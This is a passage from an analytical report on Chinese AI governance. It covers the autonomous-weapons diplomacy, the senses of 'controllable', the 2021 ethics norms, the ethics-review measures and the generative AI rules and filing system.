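China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) restates the five features as those of "unacceptable" weapons. It makes explicit that states could prohibit weapons with all five, and it again suggests the blinding laser protocol as a model. "Acceptable" weapons may be highly autonomous but "are always under human control", which means, among other things, that people can suspend them at any time. They must also comply with the laws of war, including the duty to distinguish soldiers from civilians. Each country would choose how to regulate them.

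Some weapons fit neither definition. A drone that can tell soldiers from civilians, but that nobody can recall for an hour after launch, is not "unacceptable" because it isn't indiscriminate and so lacks one of the five features. It isn't "acceptable" either, because no human can suspend it during that hour. Many of the hard cases in a real negotiation would also fit neither definition, and the paper proposes no rule for them.

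The paper's English is also hard to compare with the earlier phrases. It calls for weapons that are "secure, reliable, manageable" and lawful. The first three adjectives look like the leadership's 2018 formula, and China's central bank has translated 可控 as "managed" in another context. If "manageable" does stand for 可控 here, the diplomats applied both the formula and the human control phrase to the same weapons, within a page of each other. The UN issued the paper only in English, so readers have no Chinese text to check.

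The UN General Assembly has meanwhile voted on autonomous weapons every year since December 2023, when it passed its first resolution on them by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions (Human Rights Watch, 2024). The second resolution, in December 2024, only created a forum for discussion. It passed by 166 votes to 3, and China was one of 15 states that abstained, according to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *Resolution 79/L.77 adopted by the General Assembly on lethal autonomous weapons systems*.

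The 2025 resolution went further and asked the members of the weapons convention to complete the elements of an instrument with a view to future negotiations, according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. In October 2026 the Assembly voted 163 to 5 to call for the negotiations themselves. The Straits Times' *UN to debate rules for 'killer robots'* lists the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea as voting against and China as one of nine abstainers.

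Abstaining is milder than voting no, and China has not dropped the idea of a treaty. According to Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"*, Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations told reporters that Beijing favours a binding instrument once conditions have matured. She called its stance a "carefully cultivated ambiguity". In a working paper for the convention's members, China (2025) called the convention the best forum for the subject and stressed consensus and a balance between military needs and humanitarian concerns. The paper does not mention a ban, though most of it covers other topics, such as mine clearance.

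The convention decides by consensus, so any one of its 128 members can block a decision. At a review conference in Geneva in November 2026, most states wanted to begin negotiating binding rules. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how Russia refused to accept even the word "negotiate". According to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, the members instead agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", with 2028 as the target date, and left its legal force open. Løvold names Russia and the United States as the countries that weakened the text and does not mention China. The omission is weak evidence that China supports a treaty, since a government with doubts could stay silent while Russia objected.

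China's record on human control is a little different on nuclear weapons. In December 2025 the UN General Assembly demanded that humans control and oversee nuclear command systems, including those that use AI. Nine states voted against, including the United States, Russia, Britain and France. According to the UN's *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*, China was not one of the nine, though 44 states abstained.

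### How to tell which sense a text uses

An analyst who meets "controllable" in a translation should first find the Chinese phrase and then identify what is to be controlled. If it is a product, a chip or a supply chain, the concern is with suppliers. If it is a weapon, the text is probably about the people who operate it. If it is AI, the phrase could mean either that the state should control the technology and its effects or that people should be able to direct and stop the machine.

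The issuing body is a less reliable guide to what 可控 means. A banking regulator probably means control over procurement and an ethics committee human control of machines, but the Politburo has used the term both for AI in general and for the hardware it runs on.

The adjacent clauses usually show which kind of control is meant. Chips, patents and the word 自主 ("independent") point to suppliers, while national security and social stability point to the state. A reference to humans, or to suspending or shutting down a system, points to the machine.

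In DigiChina's translation, Xi's sentence from 2018 tells officials to analyse and prevent "potential risks in the development of AI", to protect national security and people's interests, and to make AI secure, reliable and controllable. The object is AI, so the sentence is not directly about suppliers. Xi discusses dependence on foreign technology earlier in the speech, in different words. The Politburo, which issued the sentence, does not write technical requirements. The next sentence asks for research on law and ethics and for better regulation. Nothing nearby mentions a human operator or a system that resists being stopped.

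The sentence most likely means that the state should keep AI's development and its effects on society under control. This supports Sheehan on national security, but less so on sovereign control, if that means independence from foreign suppliers. "Potential risks" is broad enough to include accidents, and 可靠 ("reliable") is at least partly a technical requirement, so the sentence doesn't show that the leadership was indifferent to technical safety. It also isn't evidence that the leadership feared AI escaping human control.

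This sorting may be too neat, because the senses arguably overlap in practice. A regulator who holds a program's source code has power over the supplier and can also check what the program does. A government that wants authority over AI needs systems that follow instructions. Kania mentions a Chinese chatbot that went offline after someone asked it whether it loved the Communist Party and it answered "No". Its operators had lost control of its output, and the Party would also have seen the answer as a political failure. Chinese drafters mix the vocabulary too. The 2021 norms place the call for human control under the heading 确保可控可信, "ensure controllability and trustworthiness".

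The different senses of "controllable" lead to different requirements, even though a single sentence can carry more than one sense and a translator who writes only "controllable" is often accurate. A bank could have met its 2019 target with Chinese-owned software that nobody had tested for faults. A foreign-built drone with a dependable recall signal could meet the requirement for human control in China's 2022 paper, but its software would still fail the ownership condition in the bank rules.

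## Ethics rules that contain safety rules: the 2021 norms and the two English camps

The September 2021 Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence called for AI to stay under human control and also covered fairness and privacy. The expert committee that wrote them called all of this 伦理 (lunli), "ethics". English-language writers have cited the document both as a statement of AI ethics and as an early sign of concern about AI safety. Both descriptions are fair, but it is a mistake to conclude from either that China has separate ethics and safety camps like those in English-language debate, or that it has only one of them.

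### Six norms under one word

The norms apply to anyone who manages, develops, supplies or uses AI. The table lists the six basic ones. The Chinese headings come from the ministry's announcement, and the content comes from CSET's English translation, *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Released* (2021). The last column is a rough guess at which English-speaking camp would claim each norm.

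| Norm | Main content | Likely camp |
|---|---|---|
| 增进人类福祉, advance human welfare | Put people and the public interest first, respect human rights, promote harmony between humans and computers | Either |
| 促进公平公正, promote fairness and justice | Share the benefits of AI, help vulnerable groups and offer them alternatives where necessary | AI ethics |
| 保护隐私安全, protect privacy and security | Obtain consent for the use of personal information; do not steal, leak or tamper with it | AI ethics |
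| 确保可控可信, ensure controllability and trustworthiness | Let people refuse an AI service, leave it or shut the system down; keep AI always under human control | AI safety, in part |
| 强化责任担当, strengthen accountability | Treat humans as ultimately responsible and do not evade investigation | Either |
| 提升伦理素养, improve ethical literacy | Learn about AI ethics, and neither underestimate nor exaggerate the risks | Neither |

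A further 18 norms cover management, research, supply and use.

The word 安全 (safety/security) is a poor guide to what this text says about AI safety. Among the six norms, it appears in the one on privacy, whose clauses are about personal data. An analyst who searched the six for 安全 to learn Chinese views on AI safety would find a rule against leaking personal information and miss the sentence on human control.

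That sentence is hard to classify. It ends a list of things a person may do: decline an AI service, stop interacting with it, or end the system's operation at any time. Verdict, a technology news site, reported that the norms focused on user autonomy and privacy, and much of the list reads like a set of customer rights. The right to end a system's operation goes further. It would matter to someone who feared a machine that resisted being switched off, but nothing in the clause indicates that the drafters had such a machine in mind. According to the ministry's announcement, the drafters considered public concern about "privacy, bias, discrimination, fairness, and so on". The announcement does not name loss of control over advanced AI among these concerns, though "and so on" could include it.

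The norms are only soft law, and CSET notes that they contain neither an enforcement procedure nor penalties.

### One document in two literatures

Two detailed English-language studies of Chinese AI ethics came out before the norms, so they dealt with earlier texts. Roberts, Cowls and colleagues (2020), in *The Chinese approach to artificial intelligence*, focused on the 2017 national AI plan. They judged the ethical debate to be at an early stage, though they found the desire to set limits on AI "present and pressing". They also discussed human control of AI weapons, but as part of international competition and not in the section on ethics.

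MERICS's *Lofty principles, conflicting incentives* describes eight principles from 2019, drafted by the science ministry's expert group, as the most official formulation of China's approach to AI ethics up to that point. One is "safety and controllability". The report uses "AI ethics" broadly, covering fatal crashes of self-driving cars and attacks that fool driving software alongside privacy and facial recognition, so even in English the phrase does not always refer to the ethics camp. But the report has almost nothing on catastrophe from far more capable systems, and only an endnote mentions one of China's earliest in-depth discussions of AI safety, in a 2017 book.

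Writers on AI ethics took up the norms quickly. In November 2021 the Montreal AI Ethics Institute published a summary by Kaushik (2021), in *AI Ethics*. The following January, Sheehan (2022), in *China’s New AI Governance Initiatives Shouldn’t Be Ignored*, sorted Chinese AI policy into three approaches. The internet regulator wrote rules for algorithms. The government-affiliated institute CAICT tested whether AI systems were trustworthy. The science ministry published ethical principles and encouraged review committees. Sheehan placed the norms in this third approach, which he compared to that of UNESCO and the OECD, which publish principles and encourage others to adopt them. When he mentioned making AI "controllable", he was discussing CAICT's tests.

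In 2024 Sheehan cited the same norms as the first hint that worries about frontier AI were entering Chinese policy. By then ChatGPT had appeared, and the phrase about human control had been repeated in Xi Jinping's Global AI Governance Initiative. In October 2023 Xue Lan, who chaired the committee that produced the norms, co-wrote a paper on extreme risks with the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao. Sheehan reports that they warned of "the marginalization or extinction of humanity" and called on large technology companies to spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

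Later events can clarify what a sentence meant, but they can also lead readers to find a meaning its writers never intended. Xue's paper is good evidence of his own views in 2023 and weaker evidence of what his whole committee thought two years earlier. Whether the norms were the *first* hint also depends on what counts as a hint, since the 2017 plan had already mentioned "robot alienation". Sheehan's claim is modest, and the text supports it. The sentence shows that in 2021 a government committee thought human control belonged on a list of ethical duties.

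### What 科技伦理 became in law

Chinese ministries were building a review system while foreign analysts were discussing principles. Ethics review in China had concentrated on medicine and the life sciences. In July 2021, two months before the norms, the science ministry published guidelines calling on universities, laboratories and companies to set up internal committees for technology ethics. In March 2022 the general offices of the Party and the State Council issued joint opinions on governing 科技伦理, "science and technology ethics". The Chinese law firm Han Kun, in a client note (2023), describes the texts of this period as broad guidance with few rules that anyone could apply.

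Such rules came with the trial Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Review, which took effect on 1 December 2023. The official notice lists ten issuing bodies, including the science and education ministries, the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences and a commission of the Central Military Commission. Because the measures were issued under a numbered notice, they are probably a regulatory document by the Library of Congress's test and rank below a ministry rule, although they cite the Law on Scientific and Technological Progress as their basis.

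The Chinese text covers research on people (including surveys and work with personal data), research on laboratory animals, and other projects that might endanger health, the environment, public order or sustainable development. An organisation working in the life sciences, medicine or AI must have an ethics committee if its research enters an ethically sensitive field. This requirement filled a gap MERICS had found in 2021, when technology firms developed most of the AI used in hospitals but did not answer to the hospitals' review committees.

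Some projects need a second review by outside experts after the organisation's own committee has approved them. *Interpretation and implementation reflection on the Measures for Scientific and Technological Ethics Review* (Zhou, Sun and Zhou, 2024), an article in a Chinese medical ethics journal, singles out this procedure as new. The summary in CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews* suggests that the drafters were concerned about genetic engineering of human germ cells, invasive brain-computer interfaces, AI models that can manipulate public opinion, and highly autonomous decision systems that could endanger life.

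A separate set of measures for AI followed. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology wrote a draft with the internet regulator, the central bank and other agencies and released it in August 2025, according to a report at the time in Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy. Ten departments adopted the final version on 20 March 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *China* (2026), an entry in a tracker of digital regulation. Xinhua's *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026) reports that the ministry published it on 3 April. The title changed from ethics "management services" (管理服务) in the draft to ethics "review and services" (审查与服务) in the final text.

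The AI measures are in force, but still on a trial basis. In May 2026 the industry ministry started a pilot programme to work out how to apply them, according to Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026). The programme begins in the provinces and provincial-level cities that already host national pilot zones for the AI industry.

The second-review list for AI has three entries, which Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* (2026) translates in full:

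- systems that integrate humans and machines and strongly affect behaviour, emotions or health;
- models, applications and systems able to influence public opinion, mobilise society or shape social consciousness;
- highly autonomous decision systems for situations that involve safety risks or risks to personal health.

Neither English-speaking camp would have written this list. It omits hiring programs that discriminate against women, a standard example for the ethics camp, so these would get only the ordinary review. It also omits models that could help someone make a biological weapon, which the safety camp would probably put first. The entry on autonomous systems is close to the safety camp's concerns, but it would apply equally to a frontier model and a simple program that sets drug doses. The entry on public opinion reflects a Chinese official priority, and its wording matters because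 a popular news app can influence opinion without manipulating anyone.

In 2022, Sheehan judged the science ministry's approach the lightest of the three and out of step with an increasingly hands-on government. The ministry was then only encouraging organisations to set up review committees, but many are now required to have them. The industry ministry now leads on AI ethics, a kind of shift he had thought possible. He expected the internet regulator to have the most influence, and one article of the 2026 measures fits that forecast. Under it, a product may not need the second review if it already has to go through a filing or similar procedure that includes ethical requirements. Many public chatbots could qualify, so the internet regulator's procedure may matter more for them than the review by ethics experts.

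### Why this "ethics" resembles research licensing

If a private company wants to build a system that sets drug doses in hospitals without a doctor's approval, the 2026 measures require the project's leader to apply to the company's ethics committee. The leader must explain where the data come from, how the algorithm works and who will use the product, and must submit a risk assessment, an emergency plan and a signed promise to follow the rules. At least five committee members, with backgrounds that include AI, ethics and law, meet to review the application. They have 30 days to approve the project, ask for changes or turn it down.

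Because the system is highly autonomous and could harm patients, the company must then apply to the provincial authorities for the second review, which takes up to another 30 days. The committee bases its final decision on the experts' opinion. After that it checks the project again, generally at least every six months, and can suspend or end it. A company without a suitable committee can hire an outside service centre for the reviews.

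Geopolitechs compares this continuing supervision to the regulation of drugs and medical research. The comparison is fair, though "licensing" is slightly too strong, because in most cases an organisation's own committee gives the permission rather than an official. Geopolitechs also writes that every company developing AI must set up a committee, but the measures refer to the 2023 rule, under which that duty depends on whether the research enters a sensitive field.

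The committee must decide whether a particular project may go ahead and with what safeguards. English-speaking critics in the ethics camp often ask different questions, such as whether the police should have facial recognition at all, usually from outside the organisation concerned. The Chinese measures do not reserve a committee seat for people a system will affect, although organisations must provide a channel for reporting violations. The 2023 measures leave matters involving national security or state secrets to other laws.

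Megvii, a Chinese facial recognition company, is an example of how little an ethics committee can have to do with social criticism. MERICS reports that Megvii was one of the few Chinese firms to set up an AI ethics committee before the government required them, and that one of its executives sat on the science ministry's expert committee. MERICS also lists Megvii among the companies associated with software for tracking ethnic minorities. A foreigner whom Megvii named as a member of its ethics committee said he had never joined.

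The system's aims also differ from a critic's. In its explanation of the 2026 measures, the industry ministry lists fairness, controllability, transparency, accountability and privacy as parts of AI ethics governance, and says this governance is needed to protect the industry's high-quality development. In *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services* (2026), CSET summarizes the earlier draft and describes the committees' task as confirming that a technology neither endangers human life nor undermines the Party-led social order.

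Some social criticism does get into the system, because reviewers must check whether a project guards against bias and "algorithmic exploitation", which Geopolitechs connects with the treatment of delivery riders and drivers. Officials' examples of ethical risk in 2026, which include discrimination, deepfakes and emotional dependence on AI, would also be familiar to the ethics camp. But a Western university's research ethics board also asks about fairness to participants, and few people would cite its forms as evidence of what social critics in its country think.

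### How a report finds its community

Foreign readers mostly encounter Chinese AI experts through reports whose compilers had to decide beforehand whom to include. Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) covers frontier risk and explains its choices unusually clearly. It includes papers with substantial Chinese authorship from April 2023 to May 2024, but only those on large models or AI for scientific research. It leaves out many safety-relevant papers on smaller models, as well as work on autonomous weapons and on protecting AI systems from theft. It sorts the included papers into categories adapted from Dan Hendrycks, an American AI safety researcher.

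They then looked at the last two or three names on each paper, where senior researchers usually appear. They listed a group if at least one of its members appeared in those positions on three or more papers, and eleven groups qualified. Concordia AI had listed 13 in October 2023 under a looser standard. The number of groups fell even though its count of frontier safety papers had risen from about 6 a month to nearly 15. The growth in papers is a real finding, but the number of groups depends heavily on the standard chosen.

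One of the eleven is ByteDance's Responsible AI team, whose name would also fit in a report on ethics. Another entry in the survey is FLAMES, a set of tests from Shanghai AI Lab that checks language models for harmlessness and for Chinese values such as harmony. Nesta, a British innovation foundation, studied official Chinese ethics principles and picked out "human-machine harmony" as their most distinctive idea. Harmony can therefore be used as evidence of Chinese ethics in one report and of Chinese safety research in another.

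Studies that begin with principles find different people. MERICS describes government advisers, company ethics codes and philosophers such as Duan Weiwen, who wants the public to help oversee AI. *China's Artificial Intelligence Ethics Policy Development in an Emergent Community of Practice* (2022) concludes that Chinese thinking on ethical AI comes from a fairly stable group of people in government, universities and business, with the government in the lead. The article approached policymaking through the idea of a community of practice, meaning people who learn from one another by working on the same problems. A researcher who starts with that idea is more likely to find one community than two.

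None of these reports claims that China has rival camps. Concordia AI even points out that Chinese industry associations with safety projects mostly work on content and data rather than frontier risk. The idea of two camps comes from readers who mistake a report's scope for a description of the country. Someone who had read only Concordia AI might think Chinese experts were preoccupied with power-seeking machines, while someone who had read only MERICS might think they had barely considered them.

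### What Chinese writers put under "ethics"

If Chinese writers were divided into the same two camps as English-language writers, few of their texts would discuss both 伦理 (ethics) and loss of control over AI, but several do.

Liu, Yang and Gao (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence Ethics Supervision in China*, discuss data and algorithm 安全, legal responsibility, social trust and the rights of machines as parts of AI ethics. Their paper appeared in a collection on AI 安全 and "independent and controllable" (自主可控) development, so it brings together three of the terms that English readers tend to treat separately. The third author, Gao Wen, is apparently the same person who lectured the Politburo in 2018 and co-wrote the warning about self-improving AI, also in 2021.

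In April 2025 the China Center for Information Industry Development (2025), a research institute under the industry ministry, published a study that divides AI's ethical risks into five types: infringement of rights, discrimination, harm to society, unclear responsibility and loss of control (失控). The Chinese term can mean a machine that nobody can stop or a technology that regulators can't keep up with. In either sense, the institute classes loss of control as an ethical risk, alongside discrimination.

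A few texts and one or two prominent people are enough to show that the categories overlap, but finding out how often they do would require sampling Chinese writing and counting. MERICS reviewed papers published since 2017 in CNKI, the largest database of Chinese academic journals. Most described the changes AI was bringing and proposed principles or regulations. Critical studies of particular applications were rare. In medicine, where research on legal and ethical problems had grown very fast since 2019, papers discussed liability for errors, the changing role of health workers, privacy and the decisions of autonomous systems. MERICS does not give the number of papers or the proportion on each subject, so we can't tell from its review how often fairness and loss of control appear together.

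Public arguments have been more specific. In 2018 Robin Li, the head of Baidu, met fierce criticism online for saying that Chinese people would trade privacy for convenience. In 2019 a visitor sued a wildlife park in Hangzhou over its facial recognition gates and won. That year users of ZAO, an app that swaps faces in videos, also objected to its handling of their data, and regulators ordered the company to correct its practices. These complaints were about present harms, and officials acted on some of them. They show that criticism of the kind associated with the ethics camp exists in China, often outside the committees and principles with "ethics" in their names. But MERICS chose these cases to illustrate public pressure, so they are not a fair sample of what people discuss.

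### A division that shared documents could hide

A document that covers both ethics and safety does not show that Chinese experts agree. Western official texts mix the same subjects. MERICS found that the main points of China's 2019 principles closely resembled EU guidelines, and Geopolitechs sees a broad similarity between the 2026 review criteria and both the OECD principles and the EU AI Act. English-speaking ethicists and safety researchers have argued for years, while governments have kept issuing lists that include both groups' concerns. A committee that wants everyone's signature tends to produce such a list, whether or not its members agree.

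Political control in China might also keep a division hidden. According to MERICS, many parties take part in the debate on AI ethics, but Beijing oversees it and keeps it within strict limits. Some of the research depends on state money, including grants from the country's largest public fund for the social sciences, and the government chooses the members of its advisory committees. Scholars who believed that talk of catastrophe distracted people from police surveillance would have trouble publishing the part about surveillance, so an outsider could infer very little from their silence on it.

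Citations would be a better test. A researcher could count how often the senior authors in Concordia AI's database and scholars who write about AI ethics in Chinese journals cite each other. If the two groups are separate communities, each would cite mainly its own members. The count would need a comparison with English-language research, because computer scientists and philosophers cite different work everywhere. Language could also skew the count if the safety papers are mostly in English and the ethics papers mostly in Chinese.

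Co-authorship is stronger evidence against a sharp division, since people seldom write papers with colleagues whose subject they consider a distraction. Gao's two papers are one example, if he is the same man, and Xue's move from chairing the ethics committee to co-writing a paper on extinction is another. But senior advisers sit on many bodies and sign many things. Links among younger researchers, who have to choose a field, would be better evidence.

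Open disputes would be the most direct evidence of two camps. According to Sheehan, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2024, Gao described artificial general intelligence as a distant possibility, while Andrew Yao and Bowen Zhou, the director of Shanghai AI Lab, argued for an urgent shift of research towards safety. So senior Chinese scientists do disagree in public, but this disagreement was about how soon the danger might come. In a dispute between ethics and safety, a Chinese ethicist might object that Xue's proposal to spend a third of research budgets on safety would take money from work on discrimination. Because of censorship, the absence of such complaints is only weak evidence of harmony. Even a few in print would strongly suggest two camps, because the people making them would have little to gain by inventing the quarrel.

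## The 2023 generative AI rules and the expert draft law

The filing procedure that can exempt a chatbot from an outside ethics review is based on rules for generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or other content. The CAC and six other agencies issued these rules in July 2023, three months after the CAC published a much stricter draft. Foreign analysts used the draft to predict that regulation would hold Chinese AI back. That October, the law professor Angela Huyue Zhang still described this as the popular view, although the final rules had dropped the clauses it was based on. The government also put a general AI law on its agenda in 2023, and scholars began writing their own drafts, which are easy to mistake for an official bill.

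### From the April draft to the July text

The table compares the draft measures with the final text. The draft is quoted from *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, translated by Huang, Toner and colleagues (2023). The final text is from AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), which reproduces China Law Translate's version.

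| Subject | April draft | Final measures |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of outputs | Content "shall be true and accurate" (真实准确) | Providers take effective measures, suited to the type of service, to make content more accurate and reliable |
| Training data | Providers must be able to ensure that data are true, accurate, objective and diverse | Providers take effective measures to improve these qualities |
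| Forbidden outputs | Filter them and, within three months, retrain the model or take similar steps to prevent a repeat | Stop and remove them promptly, correct the model and report to the authorities; no deadline for retraining |
| Penalties where no other law sets one | Warnings and correction orders; in serious cases, suspension or termination of the service and a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan | Warnings and correction orders; in serious cases, suspension of the service; no fine |
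| Systems not offered to the public | No explicit exemption | Exempt |
| Security assessment and filing | Every provider, before offering a service to the public | Only services that could influence public opinion or mobilise society |

The change on accuracy mattered most. A language model produces text from patterns in its training data, with no built-in check on whether a sentence is true, so no developer could promise that every answer would be accurate. The final text requires only that developers take measures to reduce errors, which they can do.

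The removal of the draft's fine mattered less, because even the maximum of 100,000 yuan (about US$14,000) would have been trivial for a company like Alibaba. Regulators can still suspend a service and impose penalties under the cybersecurity, data security and personal information laws. The final measures are stricter on forbidden outputs in one respect, because they require providers to report them to the authorities and the draft did not.

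The exemption for systems not offered to the public may have been more of a clarification than a concession. DigiChina's English translation has the draft apply to the research, development and use of generative AI products, "and to" the provision of services to the public, which suggests two separate activities. The Chinese has no "and": 研发、利用生成式人工智能产品,面向中华人民共和国境内公众提供服务的,适用本办法. It can be read as a single condition that covers only those who develop or use such products to serve the public in mainland China. Helen Toner of CSET, one of the translators, noticed that every later article addressed providers of products and services, and was puzzled by the "seeming contradiction". If the Chinese sets a single condition, there is no contradiction, and the draft never covered a laboratory that released nothing to the public.

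Both versions require generated content to conform to the "core socialist values" and ban incitement to subversion or separatism. Both also hold providers responsible for what their systems produce.

### What analysts predicted

DigiChina collected specialists' reactions within weeks of the draft in the forum *How will China's Generative AI Regulations Shape the Future?*. Toner thought the rules on training data might push Chinese teams to build better filters, but expected them mainly to make it harder for those teams to assemble the enormous datasets they needed to keep pace. Creemers expected Chinese services to become narrower and more practical than ChatGPT and to be built into cars and household goods, because people don't usually ask such products for political opinions. Kimball Chen, a student editor, warned that the accuracy clause could be a considerable burden "if enacted without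 revisions".

Others doubted that the CAC could enforce the draft. Paul Triolo of CSIS pointed out that censors, who were used to blocking keywords, now had to deal with a machine that composes a new answer to every question. He expected the rules to serve at first mainly as a deterrent that would make companies find their own ways to keep models politically acceptable. In *China's New AI Regulations*, a 2023 article for the newsletter ChinaTalk, Irene Zhang also asked whether the rules were enforceable.

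Sheehan, writing for the Carnegie Endowment (2023), called the accuracy requirement "a potentially insurmountable hurdle" for chatbots. His article is dated 10 July. The final measures, which bear the same date but became public three days later, dropped the requirement. He had described the draft correctly and called it a draft, but anyone who cited the passage after that week was citing a requirement that never took effect.

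Toner, Xiao and Ding (2023) made the best-known forecast in *The Illusion of China's AI Prowess*, published in *Foreign Affairs* in June. American executives and officials had said that regulation at home would give China the lead. Toner, Xiao and Ding replied that Chinese language models trailed by "years, not months", and that Chinese developers already worked under far tighter restrictions than American ones. They thought the April draft would force developers to verify the truth of both outputs and training data, a serious problem in a field that relies on text collected in bulk from the web. They concluded that Beijing's approach so far appeared so heavy-handed that it "could prove a real impediment" to Chinese firms and researchers.

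The article hedged that forecast and allowed that Chinese AI's prospects might improve, but it still treated the draft as good evidence of what companies would face. Ding himself has warned that final Chinese texts are often milder than the drafts, and the final rules were milder than this draft.

### How filing works

The Chinese word for filing, 备案, suggests placing something on record. The CAC's algorithm registry, introduced in March 2022 for systems that recommend videos or news, gave companies ten working days after launch to file. The 2023 measures refer to that procedure, so on paper a chatbot's maker seems to have the same ten days.

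Practice is different, Bit Wise writes in *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*. Bit Wise, a pseudonymous ChinaTalk contributor, read Chinese policy documents and legal commentary and spoke to several Chinese lawyers between April and June 2024, who had all guided AI companies through registration. The lawyers described two parallel registrations. The older one, for algorithms, is largely a formality. Most generative AI products offered to the public also need the second, which lawyers call the large model filing, though regulators don't use that name.

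For the large model filing, the company submits a safety/security self-assessment report, its user agreement, its rules for training data labellers, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. It also gives the provincial internet regulator accounts to test the model before launch. Some lawyers said outside agencies do this testing for the CAC. If the model's answers are unsatisfactory, the company adjusts it and tries again, sometimes over several rounds. Everyone Bit Wise spoke to agreed that the testers care most about content. One lawyer said a company can't really fail, but it can spend a long time repeating this process.

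The lawyers disagreed about whether companies start the process or wait for the CAC to ask, and about whether provincial offices test models themselves or forward the paperwork to Beijing. The procedure also kept changing. In August 2024 the head of the CAC promised to streamline it and reduce companies' costs.

Specialists disagree about whether this amounts to licensing. Bit Wise quotes Angela Zhang, who reported hearing from lawyers that many companies now only had to register their assessments with local CAC offices and did not need a licence. Sheehan wrote that regulators withheld acceptance until they were satisfied with a model, which made registration work more like a licence. Bit Wise's interviews support Sheehan's view for public chatbots, because an official who can test a product and keep it offline has the main power of a licensing authority. Zhang's description fits the products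 that need only the older registration, and it may also fit some companies in some provinces.

### What the registry counts

The CAC publishes the filings it accepts but not those it holds back. It had accepted 190 models by August 2024. In May of that year, the Chinese technology site 36Kr estimated that China had 305 models, about 45 per cent of them registered. That share is not a pass rate, because academic institutions had built 60 of the 305 and may never have meant to offer them to the public.

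Kendra Schaefer put the published records into one spreadsheet for the consultancy Trivium China. In its *Seeking the next DeepSeek*, she counted 3,739 generative AI tools as of April 2025. That total combines 3,234 registrations under the rules on "deep synthesis", which covers deepfakes and other generated media, with 505 under the newer system for generative AI services. If the lawyers are right that the older registration is mostly paperwork, only about one in seven of these tools had gone through a demanding registration process.

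The 3,739 figure also counts tools, not models or companies. It includes voice generators for telephone customer service and programs that make product pictures for online shops. Schaefer estimates that about 2,000 companies were behind the tools and warns of likely duplicates. She found 971 self-described "large models", but suspects that most were lightly adapted copies of a few well-known ones. Alibaba and its affiliates had 66 entries, while DeepSeek, the startup whose model had astonished foreign observers a few months earlier, had three.

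Qian, in *China's AI Landscape*, extended the data to November 2025 and more than 6,000 records. She found that private companies filed most of the models throughout, with state-owned firms, universities and hospitals in a secondary role. But she also found a reason to distrust the totals as a measure of innovation. Local governments pay for filings, so some companies may have filed mainly to collect the money. Dozens of cities offered one-time rewards of 500,000 to 5 million yuan, and Shanghai's Xuhui District raised its reward from 2 million to 5 million between 2023 and 2025.

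The registry also shows very little about technical progress. A whole family of models usually appears as one entry, so the registry did not record DeepSeek's successive versions in 2025. It also excludes military systems, internal company tools and services sold only abroad. An analyst can use it to learn who was offering generative AI to the Chinese public, roughly when they started and from which province, but not how good the services were.

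### DeepSeek and the failed part of the forecast

DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, about a year and a half after the *Foreign Affairs* article. Schaefer judged that the company had matched the best Western models. Alibaba, Moonshot and others competed with DeepSeek to release new versions through the rest of that year.

Chinese models may indeed have been years behind in June 2023. Toner, Xiao and Ding relied partly on Chinese researchers, who had told them the lag was at least two or three years, and they didn't say the gap could never close. But readers would naturally have concluded from the article that a country so far behind and so heavily regulated would stay far behind, and that expectation proved wrong. Toner's earlier prediction about datasets also looks wrong, at least for the leading companies.

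It is harder to say how much of the error was about regulation. Toner, Xiao and Ding gave several other reasons for the lag. Chinese laboratories relied on foreign research, which the three writers compared to a cyclist riding in the leaders' slipstream. The laboratories also relied on American chips. The writers found 17 Chinese language models built with Nvidia chips and only three built with Chinese ones. A weak economy was also pushing startups to sell abroad. Had Chinese models stayed behind, any of these could have been the cause, so it would have been wrong to attribute the lag to the rules. DeepSeek's success likewise shows that all the obstacles together did not prevent a first-rate model, but not that the rules did no harm. Relying on foreign research may even have helped, since a follower who can read the leaders' papers can catch up quickly, though taking the lead is harder.

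The strictest requirements, to guarantee that outputs and training data were true, were dropped in July 2023 before they could be tested, so a forecast that depended on them can't be judged right or wrong. Chinese developers did have to comply with censorship and the filing system, and DeepSeek produced its model under both.

The filing system probably burdens the best developers less than the draft suggested. The measures exempt work that a laboratory does not offer to the public, so it can train and test a model without permission. The wait before launch is two to five months for a newly developed model, according to Qian. That is long in this industry, but few developers have filed again for later versions. A five-month wait is a greater threat to a startup with one product and little money than to Alibaba.

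Censorship burdens developers in a different way. The *Foreign Affairs* article explained that they had only crude ways to keep a model off forbidden subjects, so making a chatbot safer often made it less useful. One Chinese chief executive joked to Xiao that the country's models could not even count to ten, because eight and nine together recall 1989, the year of the Tiananmen Square crackdown. DeepSeek's strong performance doesn't refute this, since a model can do well in mathematics and programming and still be useless on Chinese politics.

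### Angela Zhang's case for leniency

Angela Zhang (2023) drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the same rules. In October of that year, she argued in *Chinese Regulators Give AI Firms a Helping Hand* that Chinese regulation would help the country's AI companies, at least in the short term. Officials had watered down the draft, and two weeks after the final measures took effect they cleared eight companies, including Baidu and SenseTime, to launch chatbots. She expected regulators and courts to go easy on AI companies that broke the law, as they had in the early years of the consumer internet.

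*The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang 2024) explains that the Chinese state has little incentive to restrain AI companies because it makes AI policy, invests in the companies, supplies them with data and buys their products. American limits on chip exports and an economic slump from early 2023 weakened that incentive further. Harms such as discrimination, job losses and breaches of privacy had also not become an immediate threat to political stability.

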